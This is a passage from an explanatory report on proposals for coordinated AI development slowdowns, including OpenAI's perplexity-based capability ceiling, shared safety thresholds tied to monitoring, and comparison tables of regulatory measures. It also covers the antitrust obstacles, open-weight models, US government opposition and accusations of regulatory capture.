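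Pachocki had made a similar argument a few days earlier. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). He also suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing frameworks could eventually become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

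### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure such a limit. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

The table uses scores Pachocki published, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability, assuming the scores use natural logarithms and are averaged per token.

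| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but can't predict |

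Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. One milestone could be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on a further limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

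The scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that −log *p* adds up to 100 for each. If one model divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 100, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but differences in training data would remain.

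Perplexity also doesn't reflect some kinds of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became much more capable. Most of that progress came from later training and from letting models reason at length, which a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed.

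A common ceiling of this kind would be an absolute limit on each model, because it wouldn't rise when a rival released a stronger model. But it wouldn't specify how well companies must protect models below the ceiling, so a company could still copy a rival's weaker safeguards for those models. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI also asked for rules requiring a company to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. The test for passing the first threshold would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI wants these standards to be shared so that more careful companies don't fall behind.

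If every leading developer accepted such a rule, none could justify weak safeguards by pointing to another. OpenAI would also have to give up or narrow its own competitor clause, if that is still in force. But the statement doesn't say who would check compliance, or whether OpenAI would stop at the first threshold if the others refused. It says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recognise that this was happening.

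The table compares these rules and proposals.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | Does it stop a developer from copying weaker safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Companies that sign, though the AI Act also binds others | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | Partly, with an exception for protection against theft |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | State authorities | No, but a developer has to publish changes to its framework |
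| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody yet | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | Only if the model poses an imminent and very large risk |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | An outside auditor for each company | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody | Nobody | No, it asks for tools that could make an agreement possible |
| Amodei's common standards | Nobody yet | Outside evaluators inside each company | Yes, if companies agree on strict enough standards |
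| Pachocki's common limit | Nobody yet | Not specified | Not below the limit |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Nobody yet | Not specified | Yes, if all leading developers accept them |

### Competition law

Competing AI developers that agree to slow down may break US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, which courts often treat as illegal per se.

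Even under the rule of reason, good intentions may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing was unsafe could face the same objection.

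Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and information sharing. A later Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the hardest case. It cites Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

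There are several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Congress could create a safe harbour, a legal protection for cooperation that meets certain conditions.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as another Lawfare article suggests.
- A law could require every company to meet the same standard, so that they wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

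Guidance is the quickest option, but it wouldn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits. A safe harbour would have to be narrow, since companies could otherwise use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or delaying better products. Companies can also act separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026. Antitrust law generally allows a company to follow a rival's example if there is no agreement between them.

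### Other countries and open weights

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. The EU code has a wider reach because the AI Act covers any company that places an advanced model on the EU market. The promises that 16 companies, including China's Z.ai, made in Seoul in 2024 were also international. But the promises are voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

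In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that it may be best to begin with US regulation, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. The United States can regulate its own companies without waiting for China. That could slow the leading companies, but it would gain only as much time as foreign developers took to catch up. An international agreement could gain more time, but each country would need a way to check that the others were complying.

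Most of the rules above also work less well once someone has published a model's weights. A judge's order or a duty to withdraw an unsafe model then comes too late, so a government has to act before release. The EU code partly does this by requiring safeguards that resist removal through further training, and by taking the form of release into account.

### Opposition from the US government

Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", according to CNA. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. When he signed the accord, he called AI a contest with China that would probably have no second place. A government that takes this view has little reason to help companies agree on a slowdown.

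But the same government made Anthropic suspend its models in June, so it isn't opposed to every restriction. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its controls will become law. A legal requirement to use the four layers would be easier for this government to accept than a limit on the pace of progress, but the requirement alone would do little to stop companies from copying a rival's weaker safeguards.

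### Whether coordination protects the leading companies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Harrison Kinsley has complained that Amodei refuses to see the danger of concentrating control over access to intelligence. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit.

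Anthropic's draft bill is only partly open to this criticism. Its income and spending thresholds would spare small companies, so the costs would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Mowshowitz instead accuses Anthropic of protecting its business by limiting what the government could do to it. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

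Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader's best model has a log-perplexity of 0.72 and a smaller rival's has 0.78. If both may improve by at most 0.02 a year, the gap stays at 0.06 as long as both improve at that rate. If both must instead stop at 0.70, the leader soon reaches the limit and has to wait while the rival catches up. Amodei's proposal includes a limit on the rate of progress, and he says coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives some support to the critics who say a slowdown would protect the leader. OpenAI has proposed a ceiling instead, but it has not named a level, so nobody can tell how much of its lead it would give up.
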